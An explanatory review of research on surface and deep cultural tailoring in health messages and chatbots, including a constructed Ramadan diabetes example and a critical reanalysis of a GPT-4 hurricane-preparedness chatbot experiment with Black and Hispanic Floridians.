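# Surface and Deep Cultural Tailoring in Chatbots: Effects on Trust, Engagement and Inclusion

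## What surface and deep cultural tailoring mean

Cultural tailoring means adapting a message, programme or piece of software to the culture of the people who will use it. Health educators have long done this with leaflets, videos and classes, and designers now do it with chatbots. Surface tailoring changes what users can easily notice, such as the chatbot's language, slang and name, and the foods it mentions. Deep tailoring changes the substance of the advice to fit the group's values, traditions, religious beliefs, norms and history. Many researchers expect deep tailoring to work better, but their evidence comes mostly from health messages. The direct evidence from chatbots is limited and mixed.

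The distinction comes from public health. Kenneth Resnicow and colleagues proposed it in *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (1999), when most people agreed that health programmes should be culturally sensitive but few had defined what that meant. Surface structure, in their account, is the match between a programme's materials and a population's observable characteristics, through familiar people, places, language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the health behaviour the programme is trying to change.

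They expected surface structure to make people generally more receptive to a message, and deep structure to convey salience, the sense that the message bears on one's own life. In the encyclopedia entry *Ethnicity and Health*, Braithwaite and Resnicow go further, saying that surface structure makes a programme feasible and deep structure determines its impact. The claim began as a hypothesis. The same entry acknowledges that controlled trials were lacking and that researchers knew even less about deep messages than about surface ones.

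For example, they wrote that many African Americans believed the US government might be covertly encouraging the spread of HIV in their communities. A leaflet with a Black family on the cover doesn't address that belief. Braithwaite and Resnicow thought a message would probably work better if it took the suspicion into account, without necessarily endorsing or refuting it.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, applied the distinction to a chatbot that helps people prepare for hurricanes. Their surface level covers language, slang and culturally familiar names, and their deep level covers values, traditions, religious beliefs, historical contexts and cultural narratives.

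Resnicow and colleagues defined deep structure by causes, so a belief belongs to it if it helps to explain why people do or don't do the thing in question. Zhao and colleagues instead list kinds of content. A hurricane chatbot that mentions a group's traditions in passing would meet their definition, even if those traditions have no bearing on whether anyone stores water. The older definition is harder to meet because a designer has to find out what drives the behaviour before changing anything. Naderbagi, Loblay and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions*, note that this often takes interviews and other qualitative research into how religion, family, economics and government affect health.

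Deep tailoring is expensive, and projects often stop short of it. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* reports that most of the changes the project could afford involved local food, climate and communities. Ideally, according to the paper, the videos would also have fitted each setting's family structures, economic conditions and gender roles.

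### Sorting the cues

The table sorts the cues that designers use most, with invented examples.

| Cue | Usual level | Example in a chatbot | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Surface | It replies in Spanish | Some users cannot use the chatbot at all without it |
| Slang | Surface | It uses a group's casual phrases | Members of the group differ in how they speak |
| Name | Surface | It introduces itself as Rosa | A name hints at an identity behind it |
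| Greeting | Surface | It opens with "Ramadan Mubarak" | The greeting may be religious |
| Food | Surface | It suggests lentils in place of pasta | Religious law may govern the diet |
| Values | Deep | It plans for the household, since the household decides together | A slogan about family can stand in for the plan |
| Traditions | Deep | It arranges advice around a festival or a fast | It can name the festival and leave the advice as it was |
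| Religious belief | Deep | It takes a duty and its exemptions into account | People of one faith differ in observance |
| Historical narrative | Deep | It allows for a community's reasons to distrust an agency | It can mention the history and then send the user to that agency |

The right-hand column is included because few of these cues belong to only one level. A religious greeting is a surface cue, a couple of words that a designer can easily add or delete. But it refers to a deep matter, so a user who reads it may reasonably expect the advice that follows to reflect some knowledge of the religion, and the chatbot may not meet that expectation.

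Researchers draw the line between surface and deep in different places. *CultureScope* (2025), a taxonomy for testing how well language models understand cultures, classifies greetings, naming conventions and customs about pork as behavioural patterns, but modest dress as a core value. Yet the same religious law can require both the diet and the dress. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) group the South African greeting "Sawubona", titles such as "Mama", and references to the Bible or to ancestors under one heading, cultural context. They treat changes to the theory and the therapy as the deep ones.

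An image can be ambiguous in the same way. Naderbagi and colleagues describe a health app for India whose developers came to recognise that communal decisions are important there, and added an animation of a person discussing high blood pressure with family and friends. The animation changes what users see on the screen, but the developers added it to reflect a cultural value.

Language is the hardest feature to classify as surface or deep, because it can be a matter of style or of access. A user who reads only Spanish needs a chatbot that uses Spanish. For a bilingual user, switching to Spanish is a stylistic choice and may be the wrong one, since Braithwaite and Resnicow point out that some bilingual groups prefer English and others a mixture. They regarded the need for materials in people's own language as largely self-evident, but wanted researchers to test most other surface features.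 An experiment that finds no benefit from Spanish among fluent English speakers therefore has no bearing on whether a service should offer it.

Designers will find little official guidance on such cases. In *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues (2019) searched seven databases for guidance on adapting health programmes and found 38 papers describing 35 sources. Several of these used Resnicow's two levels, but Movsisyan and colleagues called the distinction "rather theoretical" and found no guidance paper with a specific method for applying it.

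They also recorded a nearly opposite use of the same terms. Some guidance uses "deep structure" for a programme's core components, which make it effective and which adapters should leave alone, and "surface structure" for the optional parts they may change. Readers who apply these definitions to cultural tailoring will wrongly think deep tailoring is a mistake.

A rough test for most of the cues in the table is whether the advice would have to change if the cue were removed. If it wouldn't, the cue is surface tailoring.

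### A constructed example: diabetes and Ramadan

The user and the answers here are invented. A Muslim man with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot how he should eat during Ramadan, the month in which Muslims take no food or drink from dawn to sunset. They eat one meal before dawn, called suhoor, and another after sunset, called iftar. A generic answer might read:

> During a daytime fast, divide your calories between a meal before dawn and a meal after sunset, with one or two snacks. Choose high-fibre foods, fruit and vegetables, and limit sweet drinks and desserts. Drink plenty of water overnight. Check your blood sugar often, and stop fasting if it falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 300. See your doctor first, because your medicines may need a new dose or new timing.

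The advice follows the International Diabetes Federation's *Ramadan and Diabetes* (2024), a leaflet for patients. With only surface changes it becomes:

> Ramadan Mubarak! See your doctor before you fast, because your medicines may need a new dose or timing. Divide your calories between suhoor and iftar, with one or two snacks. Lentil soup, fruit and salad are good choices, but go easy on the baklava and sweet drinks. Drink plenty of water overnight. Check your blood sugar often, and stop fasting if it falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 300.

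This is friendlier, and it may be easier to picture at the table. Every instruction is the same. (The baklava is also a guess about where the man's family comes from, and would be no help in Jakarta.) An answer with deep tailoring starts from a different question:

> Before you plan the meals, you should decide whether to fast. Fasting is a duty, but the Quran exempts people who are ill. They can make up the days later, or feed someone in need if they can't. You should ask your doctor to assess your risk well before the month begins, and you can speak to an imam if the answer troubles you. Testing your blood and injecting insulin do not break the fast. If your blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 300, you should stop fasting at once, even if iftar is ten minutes away, because the exemption is meant for moments like that. At family meals, you can share the food but fill up on vegetables,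 beans and water and keep the sweets small. It may help to tell your relatives beforehand, so that nobody takes a small helping as an insult.

Published sources support the religious points. The federation's leaflet opens with the Quranic verse that lets anyone who is ill fast an equal number of other days instead, and it lists glucose tests and insulin injections as things that do not break a fast. *Improving knowledge on the management of diabetes mellitus during Ramadan* describes fidya, the compensation for missed days, which is usually meals or money for the poor. The attention to the family meal also has a medical basis. The American Diabetes Association warns in *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), a chapter of its care standards, that in many communities the meal that ends the fast is rich in carbohydrates, added sugar and fat.

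The medical literature suggests that the religious reasoning is more than courtesy. Endotext's *Diabetes Management During Ramadan* estimates that about 79% of Muslims with type 2 diabetes and about 43% of those with type 1 fast, despite the exemption. According to the association's chapter, roughly half of all episodes of low blood sugar occur in the last few hours of the fast. In one study reported in *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?*, 75% of participants avoided breaking their fast close to iftar even when their blood sugar was low. All three invented answers include the instruction to stop fasting if blood sugar falls below 70, but people resist it most in the hours when it matters most. Only the deep answer addresses that resistance, so it engages deep structure in Resnicow's original sense, a force that acts on the behaviour.

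Good deep tailoring also needs facts about the individual. Afandi, Suliman and colleagues attach religious guidance to each level of medical risk in *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*. A score of 0 to 3 means low risk, and fasting remains obligatory. From 3.5 to 6, the safety of fasting is uncertain, and fasting is preferred but the patient may have grounds for an excuse. Above 6, doctors advise strongly against fasting and Islamic rulings support an exemption.

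Suppose the man has had diabetes for twelve years (0.5 points), takes gliclazide, a drug that makes the body release insulin (0.5), has an A1C (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 8% (0.5), tests his blood less often than he should (1) and has had no teaching about fasting (1). If nothing else adds points, he scores 3.5 on the table in the association's chapter, which is moderate risk. A course on how to fast with diabetes would lower his score to 2.5, and the guidance on fasting would change from "preferred" to "obligatory". A chatbot told only that he is Muslim and diabetic cannot determine which guidance applies to him.

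*Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, a set of recommendations from the Arab Diabetes Forum, objects that the calculator has relied more on expert opinion than on data. Afandi and colleagues themselves list a study from Bangladesh in which 71% of patients fasted despite a high-risk rating and few had complications. A chatbot that pressed the exemption on every user with diabetes would overstate the medical case for not fasting and, for many users, the religious case too.

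The deep answer also assumes that the man feels bound by the duty and that he eats with relatives. Braithwaite and Resnicow warn against "ethnic glossing", or treating a group's members as if they were all alike, and note large differences in religiosity even within groups that look uniform. A chatbot can ask the user about such differences, while a leaflet's writer has to guess, and this may be the chatbot's main advantage here.

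Nobody has tested these three answers, and a trial comparing them as written would be hard to interpret. The deep answer is the longest and contains useful facts that the others lack, such as the point about insulin injections. If users preferred it, the extra information might be the whole reason. Braithwaite and Resnicow recommended comparing materials with the same scientific content and length, so that only the cultural element varies.

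### Trust, credibility, reliance and engagement

Whether tailoring works depends on what the researcher measures. Credibility is a user's rating of how believable, accurate and trustworthy the chatbot is. Zhao and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot from 1 to 7 on how believable, accurate, trustworthy, biased and complete it was. Trust is a willingness to depend on the chatbot when it could be wrong. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire or, better, with a choice that has something at stake. Reliance is whether the user acts on the chatbot's suggestion, which researchers can measure by observing what the user does. Engagement is how much and how long people use the chatbot, and whether they intend to return or to act on what they have read.

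These concepts overlap on paper, since "trustworthy" is one of the five credibility items, but they can easily differ in practice. The man in the example may find the advice credible but not rely on it, rating it as accurate and still waiting out the last ten minutes before sunset with low blood sugar. He may also rely on a chatbot he has little trust in because no doctor is awake before dawn. He may chat for an hour because he enjoys the company, or leave after one minute because the chatbot answered his question. If success were measured in minutes, only the hour-long chat would count as one.

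There is already some evidence of such a split in chatbots. When Zhao and colleagues varied their chatbot's tone, formal wording lowered ratings of its friendliness and, with friendliness held constant, raised ratings of its credibility. A designer who measured only friendliness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about credibility. Reliance matters most for health or safety, and a questionnaire at the end of a short session can't measure it.

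### Why a familiar cue might matter

The usual explanation for why a name or a bit of slang might affect trust in software is a theory called "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people often apply social rules to computers without noticing. Cues such as a name or a conversational tone strengthen this response by creating social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone rather than operating a tool. Zhao and colleagues extend the theory to group membership. People treat members of their own group differently from outsiders, so if they apply social rules to computers, they should apply this one too. A chatbot whose cues match the user's racial identity would then come across as a fellow member, and the user might trust it more and engage with it more deeply, even while knowing that it has no ethnicity.

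The argument is about cues, and it would hold even if the advice behind them were generic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of how people interact with computers deal mainly with surface cues and mental shortcuts, and do little to explain how embedded values and beliefs might build trust. A designer who follows Nass would expect a familiar name to raise trust by itself, while one who follows Resnicow would expect the name to make people more willing to listen to the chatbot, and any change in what they do to come from the advice.

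## Health messages, where the claim for deep tailoring began

The main statistical support for deep tailoring comes from *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (Huang and Shen, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 58 experimental comparisons from 36 articles on cancer messages, covering 30,006 people. Culturally tailored messages had a small but significant effect on persuasion (r = .120), and deep tailoring had a significantly stronger effect than surface tailoring.

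Here r is the correlation between receiving a tailored message and being persuaded. Its square, about 1.4%, is the share of the variation in persuasion associated with tailoring. Another common measure, d, is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), or about 0.24. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the tailored message would be the more persuaded about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if tailoring had no effect. An effect of this size could be worthwhile in a campaign that reaches a million people, but it would be hard to notice in a clinic.

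Tailored health materials in general seem to have an even smaller effect. Noar and colleagues (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 people, and found an average effect on health behaviour of r = .074, or a d of about 0.15. They measured changes in behaviour, while persuasion can also include changes of attitude or intention, which are easier to produce. The two reviews also cover different topics and kinds of material, so the difference between .074 and .120 can't be read as the effect of adding culture.

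### Why the deep-versus-surface result is weak

The comparison of deep with surface tailoring has a similar problem. Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment similar, but Huang and Shen compared averages across experiments, which they had sorted by how deep the tailoring went. Participants weren't randomly assigned to deep or surface tailoring across those experiments, so any other difference between the two sets of studies could have produced the gap.

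Several things other than depth could explain why the deep messages did better. They may have dealt with a cancer test that people are more easily persuaded to take, or addressed a group that was readier to listen. A team that sets out to learn a community's values will probably spend months on interviews and drafts, and that work may improve its leaflet in ways that have little to do with values. Deep messages also tend to include the surface features, so their readers may get more tailoring overall.

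Noar and colleagues found that the effect of tailored print varied with the health behaviour, the population, the number of contacts, the length of follow-up and what the comparison group received. If the deep programmes had more often sent several mailings and compared them with no mailing at all, they would have looked better even if the cultural values added nothing. Huang and Shen examined cancer type, ethnicity, message format and study design, among other factors, but they could hardly measure the care that went into each message.

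Two older experiments come closer to a fair test, because they randomly assigned people to videos that varied the presenter and the content in steps. *The Role of Culture in Health Communication* (Kreuter and McClure, 2004) describes both. Herek and colleagues showed 174 Black adults one of three videos about AIDS. In one, a White announcer gave a multicultural message, and in another, a Black announcer gave the same message. In the third, a Black announcer gave a message written for African Americans, which appealed to their history of sticking together to survive. Viewers rated this video more credible, more attractive and higher in quality than the other two.

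Kalichman and Coley also measured behaviour. They showed 100 Black women in a Milwaukee clinic one of three versions of a video on HIV testing. A Black man narrated one version, a Black woman narrated another, and the same woman narrated a third with added lines about what a viewer's family stood to lose if she skipped the test. Among women who said afterwards that they meant to be tested, 63% of those who saw the version with added lines had a test within two weeks, compared with 23% of those who saw the woman's plain version and none of those who saw the man's.

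These numbers are striking and favour content over a matching face, but they are fragile. The percentages leave out every woman who did not intend to be tested, so each group was small and included women based on an answer they gave after watching. A warning that your family could lose you might also move people of any background, but only Black women saw the videos, so the results can't test this. The AIDS video raises a different doubt, because a line about sticking together can appeal to a value without changing the medical advice.

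### What counts as deep in a health message

The result also depends on how researchers sort the messages. Kreuter, Lukwago and colleagues (2003), in *Achieving cultural appropriateness in health promotion programs*, proposed a typology of five strategies that other researchers have used widely:

- Peripheral strategies change the packaging, such as colours, fonts and pictures.
- Evidential strategies present facts about how a problem affects the group, for example the number of African Americans who will be diagnosed with colorectal cancer this year.
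- Linguistic strategies provide the material in the group's own language.
- Constituent-involving strategies bring members of the community into the work.
- Sociocultural strategies build the message on the group's values, beliefs and behaviour, and correspond to Resnicow's deep structure.

Evidential messages, such as risk statistics, are hard to classify as surface or deep. Huang and Shen count them as surface tailoring, alongside language and diet. But Kreuter and McClure cite research in which believing that a problem affects people "like you" can prompt someone to consider taking precautions and to plan them. That effect is close to the salience Resnicow expected from deep structure. Moving risk statistics into the deep category might widen or narrow the gap between the surface and deep averages.

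Lapinski and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, object that the typology mixes up what a message contains with how people made it. Involving the community is part of the process, and a team can do it thoroughly but still change only the photographs in a leaflet. Lapinski and colleagues therefore describe content and process separately.

Their scale for process has five steps. In outreach, experts write the message without much input from the community. In consultation, they ask for people's views, perhaps in focus groups, but make the final decisions. In involvement, the experts and the community exchange information and cooperate, but the experts are still in charge. In a participatory project, they share the decisions, and in a community-driven one, the community leads and may ask researchers for help. A developer who writes a few lines about a group's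 values into a chatbot's instructions, without asking anyone in the group, would be at the first step, even though the content is deep.

For content, Lapinski and colleagues list visual design, language, communication style, arguments and evidence, the recommended action, and appeals to identity and values. The recommended action is easy to overlook. In one of their examples, a message suggests traditional games or dance for exercise instead of the gym. This changes the advice itself, which adding a quotation about community spirit would not do.

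They then applied the scheme to 63 American studies published between 2010 and 2020. Three-quarters of the studies used design features, typically pictures or presenters matched to the audience's race or ethnicity. About half (49%) addressed cultural identity, 40% adapted the language, and just over a quarter used deep cultural values. In 73% of the studies, the community had no part in the work or was involved only through outreach or consultation. Only one study defined culture, and many used race or ethnicity as a stand-in for it.

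Most of the theories named in these studies explain how people change their behaviour, but do little to explain why a culturally adapted message should work better than an ordinary one. Many of the programmes also changed several things at once. A diabetes programme for Korean Americans in New York combined photographs of Korean food and Korean-speaking health workers with discussions of what families expect when they eat together. Combining these is sensible, but if the programme works, nobody can tell which part was responsible.

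### Tailoring to a person, targeting a group

Lapinski and colleagues also found that researchers use the word "tailoring" loosely. Strictly, tailoring means fitting a message to one person after measuring something about that person, while targeting means writing one message for a whole group. About 86% of the 63 studies called their work cultural tailoring, but only 25% met the strict definition. Another 31% mixed tailoring and targeting, and the rest used targeting alone. Most of the evidence for "tailored" messages therefore comes from messages that assume a group's members share a culture.

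Kreuter's own trial is an exception. Kreuter, Sugg-Skinner and colleagues (2005), in *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake*, recruited 1,227 lower-income African American women from ten public health centres. They measured each woman's religiosity, collectivism (the weight she gives to the group over the individual), racial pride, and time orientation (whether she thinks more about the present or the future). Two women of the same race, age and neighbourhood could therefore receive different articles. The trial shows that printed material can be tailored in this way if each reader first answers a questionnaire. A chatbot can ask such questions in conversation.

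The researchers assigned the women at random to usual care or to one of three series of six magazines. One series used the cultural measures, another used standard psychological factors in behaviour change, and the last used both. Women aged 40 to 65 read about mammograms and younger women about fruit and vegetables. The results after 18 months were:

| Magazines received | Reported getting a mammogram | Change in daily servings of fruit and vegetables |
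|---|---|---|
| Behavioural and cultural | 76% | +0.96 |
| Behavioural only | 65% | +0.43 |
| Cultural only | 64% | +0.25 |
| None (usual care) | 55% | +0.59 |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, because both groups received behavioural tailoring. Among women who also received cultural tailoring, 76% reported a mammogram, compared with 65% of those who did not. With groups of equal size, this difference corresponds to r ≈ .12, so it also illustrates the size of Huang and Shen's average effect.

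Cultural tailoring alone did much less. Women who received it were about as likely to get mammograms as women who received behavioural tailoring, and their fruit and vegetable intake improved less than that of women who received no magazine. The advantage of the combined version is also uncertain. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services* (Healey et al., 2017) reports that the combined version's mammogram rate was not significantly higher than the behavioural version's, and describes the increases in fruit and vegetable intake as comparable.

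The women's reactions to the magazines may help explain why cultural tailoring alone had weak effects. Kreuter, Skinner and colleagues report in *Responses to behaviorally vs culturally tailored cancer communication among African American women* (2004) that women liked the purely cultural magazines better, but that the cultural material at first obscured the health message. Kreuter and McClure add that readers of the purely cultural magazines remembered less after one month than the other readers did, though the difference had disappeared by six months. A chatbot that talks warmly about faith and family could have the same problem, particularly if people use it only once.

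The trial can't show whether deep tailoring works better than surface tailoring, because no group received magazines with only surface changes. Nor did any group receive a cultural magazine written for African American women in general, so the trial can't show that the questionnaires were worth the effort. Kreuter and Haughton (2006), in *Integrating culture into health information for African American women*, later used data from a cultural tailoring study to weigh the pros and cons of the two approaches.

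### Adapted versions against standard ones

Healey and colleagues looked for experiments comparing culturally adapted programmes with standard ones. Their table covers 31 studies, and "no significant difference" is by far the most common entry. Resnicow himself, with colleagues, tested culturally tailored materials about fruit and vegetables with 560 African Americans and found no significant difference in what people ate after three months.

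Some of the adapted programmes helped. In a trial with 1,422 African American smokers, those who received adapted counselling and materials had a higher quit rate after 12 months, although abstinence did not differ at six. In other trials, the standard version did better on some measures. Holt and colleagues compared a spiritually themed session on colorectal cancer with a non-spiritual one. More people in the non-spiritual group reported a stool test in the past year, but the groups did not differ on colonoscopies. The spiritual session was deep tailoring by most definitions because its theme was religious.

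A 2009 trial by Webb is the most instructive for chatbot designers. She gave 261 African Americans either a standard booklet on quitting smoking or a culturally targeted one. Readers of the targeted booklet found it more attention-grabbing and encouraging, and were more satisfied with its content. But readers of the standard booklet rated theirs more credible and were nearly twice as likely to try to quit.

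### Newer meta-analyses

More recent reviews have not resolved the question. *Promising Directions* (Llave, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) pooled trials of psychological and behavioural programmes for people with advanced cancer. Programmes with only surface adaptations did no better than their comparison groups on quality of life (g = −0.03, where g is read much like d). Those with both surface and deep adaptations did far better (g = 1.77).

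That is about seven times the average effect of the cancer messages, which is a reason to doubt it. The figure for deep tailoring comes from four studies, the results varied widely between trials, and the comparison is again between different studies. The two kinds of programme did not differ significantly in their effect on distress. Llave and colleagues themselves advise "substantial caution". Most of these programmes were also courses of support with a trained person, which makes them very different from a leaflet or a chatbot's reply.

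Advertising has a similar literature on appeals to cultural values. The latest review, *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), states its conclusion in its title.

*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) is the review closest to chatbots and also the most discouraging. It covers 13 randomised trials of websites, apps and text-message programmes adapted for a new cultural group. The adapted programmes had no significant overall effect on health behaviour in the short term (g = 0.10) or the long term (g = 0.20), compared with control groups that received another programme or usual care. Only the programmes on physical activity showed a clear benefit (g = 0.48), in three trials with 296 people.

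Supporters of deep tailoring can argue that the disappointing average may be weak evidence about deep adaptation, because nine of the 13 programmes changed only the surface. Balci and colleagues also consider this possibility, but there were too few trials to check it. None of the trials compared an adapted programme with its unadapted original, so even a large benefit might have come from the original programme rather than the adaptation. Balci and colleagues recommend testing adapted programmes against the originals or simple translations of them.

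## A hurricane-preparedness chatbot for Black and Hispanic Floridians

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea of deep tailoring from health messages to a chatbot. In February and March 2024, they asked 441 adults in Florida to imagine that a hurricane was forecast for the coming weeks and to chat about it with a GPT-4 bot that played a member of a state emergency management team. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, with quotas that produced a sample of 148 White, 150 Black and 143 Hispanic people. Of these participants, 94% had been through a hurricane before.

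The experiment varied the chatbot's tone and cultural tailoring. The informal bot used casual language, acronyms and emojis, while the formal one wrote like an official agency. Among Black and Hispanic participants, 154 talked to a culturally tailored bot and 139 to a generic one. All White participants got the generic bot.

Participants had to chat for at least five minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. On average, they chatted for 6 minutes and 42 seconds and sent about eight messages. Because this average is so close to the required minimum, the time they spent is a very weak measure of engagement.

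### How the prompt used race

Before the chat, participants chose their primary racial or ethnic identity. The software then inserted that answer into a placeholder in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the first message. The prompt included instructions for GPT-4 to adapt its "language, tone, slang, acronyms, emojis, and other textual cues" to the participant's race and to provide information on the "common needs and challenges" of that group's communities in Florida.

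For much of the tailoring, the researchers named a group and relied on GPT-4 to infer what its members would want. This is close to outreach, the lowest step on the scale of community involvement that Lapinski and colleagues proposed. The researchers did some consultation by having 40 people from several racial groups try the bot first. In response to their feedback, the team made the bot start in English before offering other languages and stopped it from promising actions such as dialling 911.

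The table sorts the tailored elements. As a rough test, the last column shows whether removing each element would require changing the advice.

| Element | Level | Does the advice depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar name, such as Luis Garcia | Surface | No |
| Slang, emojis and other cues adapted to race | Surface | No |
| Spanish (Hispanic participants only) | Surface for fluent English speakers | No, but some people need it to use the bot at all |
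| Culturally relevant items in the emergency kit | Mostly surface | A little, because the packing list changes |
| Needs and concerns of the community | Deep | Only if the bot acts on them as well as acknowledging them |
| Family unity | Deep | Only if the evacuation plan keeps the household together |
| Cultural preservation | Deep | Only if it changes what people protect or take with them |

Another element is harder to classify as surface or deep tailoring. Lananna reports in *Can AI be used for crisis communication?*, an article from the University of North Carolina, that the tailored bots would direct Latino users to Hispanic churches or community centres. This changes where a person might go for help, so it passes the test. It would be deep tailoring in Resnicow's sense if people trust a church and avoid a county office. Otherwise, it only gives them a more local place to go.

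The three elements in the lower rows count as deep tailoring under Zhao and colleagues' definition, but they meet Resnicow's stricter definition only if they address something that affects whether people prepare for hurricanes.

### From the text to the user

Zhao and colleagues checked that the prompts had worked by having GPT-4 grade the transcripts. It gave each conversation a point for each of five signs of tailoring, such as a culturally familiar name or an offer of another language. Tailored conversations averaged 3.76 and generic ones 0.86, a large gap of 2.57 standard deviations. Three human coders' judgments of 20 transcripts correlated fairly well with GPT-4's scores (0.73).

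Users noticed much less of a difference. In the questionnaire, Black and Hispanic participants rated how relevant the information was to their community's needs and interests on a scale from 1 to 5. The generic bot averaged 3.38 and the tailored one 3.73, a statistically significant but small difference (d = 0.32).

The difference between the measures may be part of the explanation. The transcript score counts signs of tailoring, and a name counts as much as a cultural value. Users instead rated relevance, and a bot can call itself Luis without giving Hispanic users more relevant advice about hurricanes. Generic advice is also relevant to a community in the path of a storm, which is probably why the untailored bot already scored above the middle of the scale.

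### How much credibility the tailoring added

The main analysis was a structural equation model, a set of regressions fitted together to estimate how one variable may affect another through a third. Assignment to the tailored bot raised perceived tailoring (b = 0.21), and perceived tailoring predicted credibility (b = 0.14). The product of these coefficients, 0.21 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03, estimates how much the tailored bot raised credibility through perceived tailoring.

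Tailoring added about 0.03 points of credibility on a scale from 1 to 7, assuming the coefficients are unstandardised. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether they are, but the other published numbers make it fairly clear. A standardised effect of assignment on perceived tailoring would be close to the raw correlation between the two, which is 0.10, and the reported coefficient is not. A standardised effect of −1.00 for tone on friendliness would also be hard to reconcile with a raw correlation of −0.31.

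Tone had much larger effects:

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Tailored bot → perceived tailoring (1 to 5) | +0.21 |
| One point of perceived tailoring → credibility (1 to 7) | +0.14 |
| **Tailored bot → credibility, by this route** | **+0.03** |
| Formal tone → friendliness (1 to 7) | −1.00 |
| Formal tone → credibility, with friendliness held constant | +0.58 |
| One point of friendliness → credibility | +0.45 |
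| **Formal tone → credibility, both routes added** | **+0.13** |

The bold rows are calculated from the others. The +0.58 figure is the difference in credibility between formal and informal bots that users found equally friendly. But formality clearly made the bot seem less friendly, and less friendly bots seemed less credible, which takes away 1.00 × 0.45 = 0.45 points. The remaining 0.13 is consistent with the raw correlation between formal tone and credibility, a non-significant 0.06. The evidence that formality made the bot more credible overall is therefore weak.

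Tailoring has an even smaller estimated effect on what people might do. Each additional point of credibility was associated with 0.35 points more willingness to share the information, 0.29 points more intention to seek information from government agencies, and 0.19 points more confidence about being prepared. Through this chain of effects, the tailored bot would increase willingness to share by about 0.01 points on a 7-point scale. The indirect effects Zhao and colleagues report are a little larger because they start with perceived tailoring, which leaves out the weak link between actual and perceived tailoring.

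Zhao and colleagues also report that, among Black and Hispanic participants, perceived tailoring predicted friendliness (b = 0.33), which in turn predicted credibility (b = 0.64), though I would be careful with the first number.

This estimate may instead be for the step from assignment to perceived tailoring. Its size and standard error (0.13) are close to what you would expect for that step in this group, where the raw difference was 0.35.

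### The raw correlations

A simpler check is to ask whether people who were given the tailored bot rated it more highly. These are the raw correlations between assignment to tailoring and each outcome:

| Outcome | Correlation with assignment to tailoring |
|---|---|
| Friendliness | −0.03 |
| Credibility | −0.09 |
| Intention to share information | −0.02 |
| Intention to seek information | 0.03 |
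| Sense of preparedness | 0.01 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The largest, for credibility, is about −0.18 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval roughly −0.37 to +0.01), the opposite of the expected direction.

The meaning of these figures depends on which participants they include. In the same table, Zhao and colleagues report a sample of 441 and a 52% share assigned to tailoring, but only 154 people, or 35% of 441, talked to a tailored bot. The most likely explanation is that the survey software assigned everyone to "tailored" or "generic", and that White participants received the generic bot whatever their label. If half of the White participants were labeled "tailored", the share would be 52%.

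The other numbers fit this reading. Among Black and Hispanic participants, a d of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between assignment and perceived tailoring. The correlation in the table is 0.10, about what you would get if you added participants, making up a third of the sample, whose label did not affect what they saw.

If that is right, the path of 0.21 is diluted too. Replacing it with the raw gap of 0.35 among Black and Hispanic participants gives an indirect effect on credibility of 0.35 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 points, which is still tiny. Correlations for Black and Hispanic participants alone would be more informative than those in the table. Other researchers could calculate them, since Zhao and colleagues offer the data on request.

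Tailoring could have a small positive effect through perceived tailoring and still have no overall benefit, or even a negative overall effect, if it also put some users off in another way. Slang may have done this. One participant told the bot, "I don't like the slang you are using," though the informal tone could just as easily have prompted that complaint as the tailoring.

Public accounts of the experiment are more confident. Zhao, in *How Generative AI is transforming strategic communication research*, writes that chatbots reflecting users' cultural background "were seen as more credible". It is more accurate to say that people who found their bot relevant to their community also found it more credible, because the raw correlation doesn't support a claim about the bots people were assigned. The University of Florida's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities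 Prepare for Florida Hurricanes* makes an even stronger claim in its headline, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot and did not measure whether anyone prepared.

### What the design leaves open

The researchers randomised which bot each person used, but they couldn't control how relevant people found it. The link between perceived tailoring and credibility is therefore a correlation with several possible explanations. Someone who asks about generators and gets a good answer may rate the bot as both relevant and credible without thinking about culture. Someone who already trusts chatbots may rate the bot highly on everything. Or people may find the bot believable first and then decide that it must be relevant to them.

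The design also can't separate surface from deep tailoring, because the tailored bot combined the name, the slang, the kit items and the family values. Even if the tailoring had greatly increased credibility, a designer wouldn't have known whether to research users' culture in depth or just change the bot's name. Lombard and Xu, who study social responses to technology, think that individual social cues probably have different effects, which is a good reason to test them one at a time.

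The HAII-TIME model helps to explain what such a test might look for. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, set it out in *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020). Its name combines "human–AI interaction" with his earlier "theory of interactive media effects". The model describes two routes by which an AI system can affect its users. Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* quotes Sundar as saying the cue route rests on "superficial indicators" of how the AI looks or what it apparently does. The action route is about how the system collaborates with the user.

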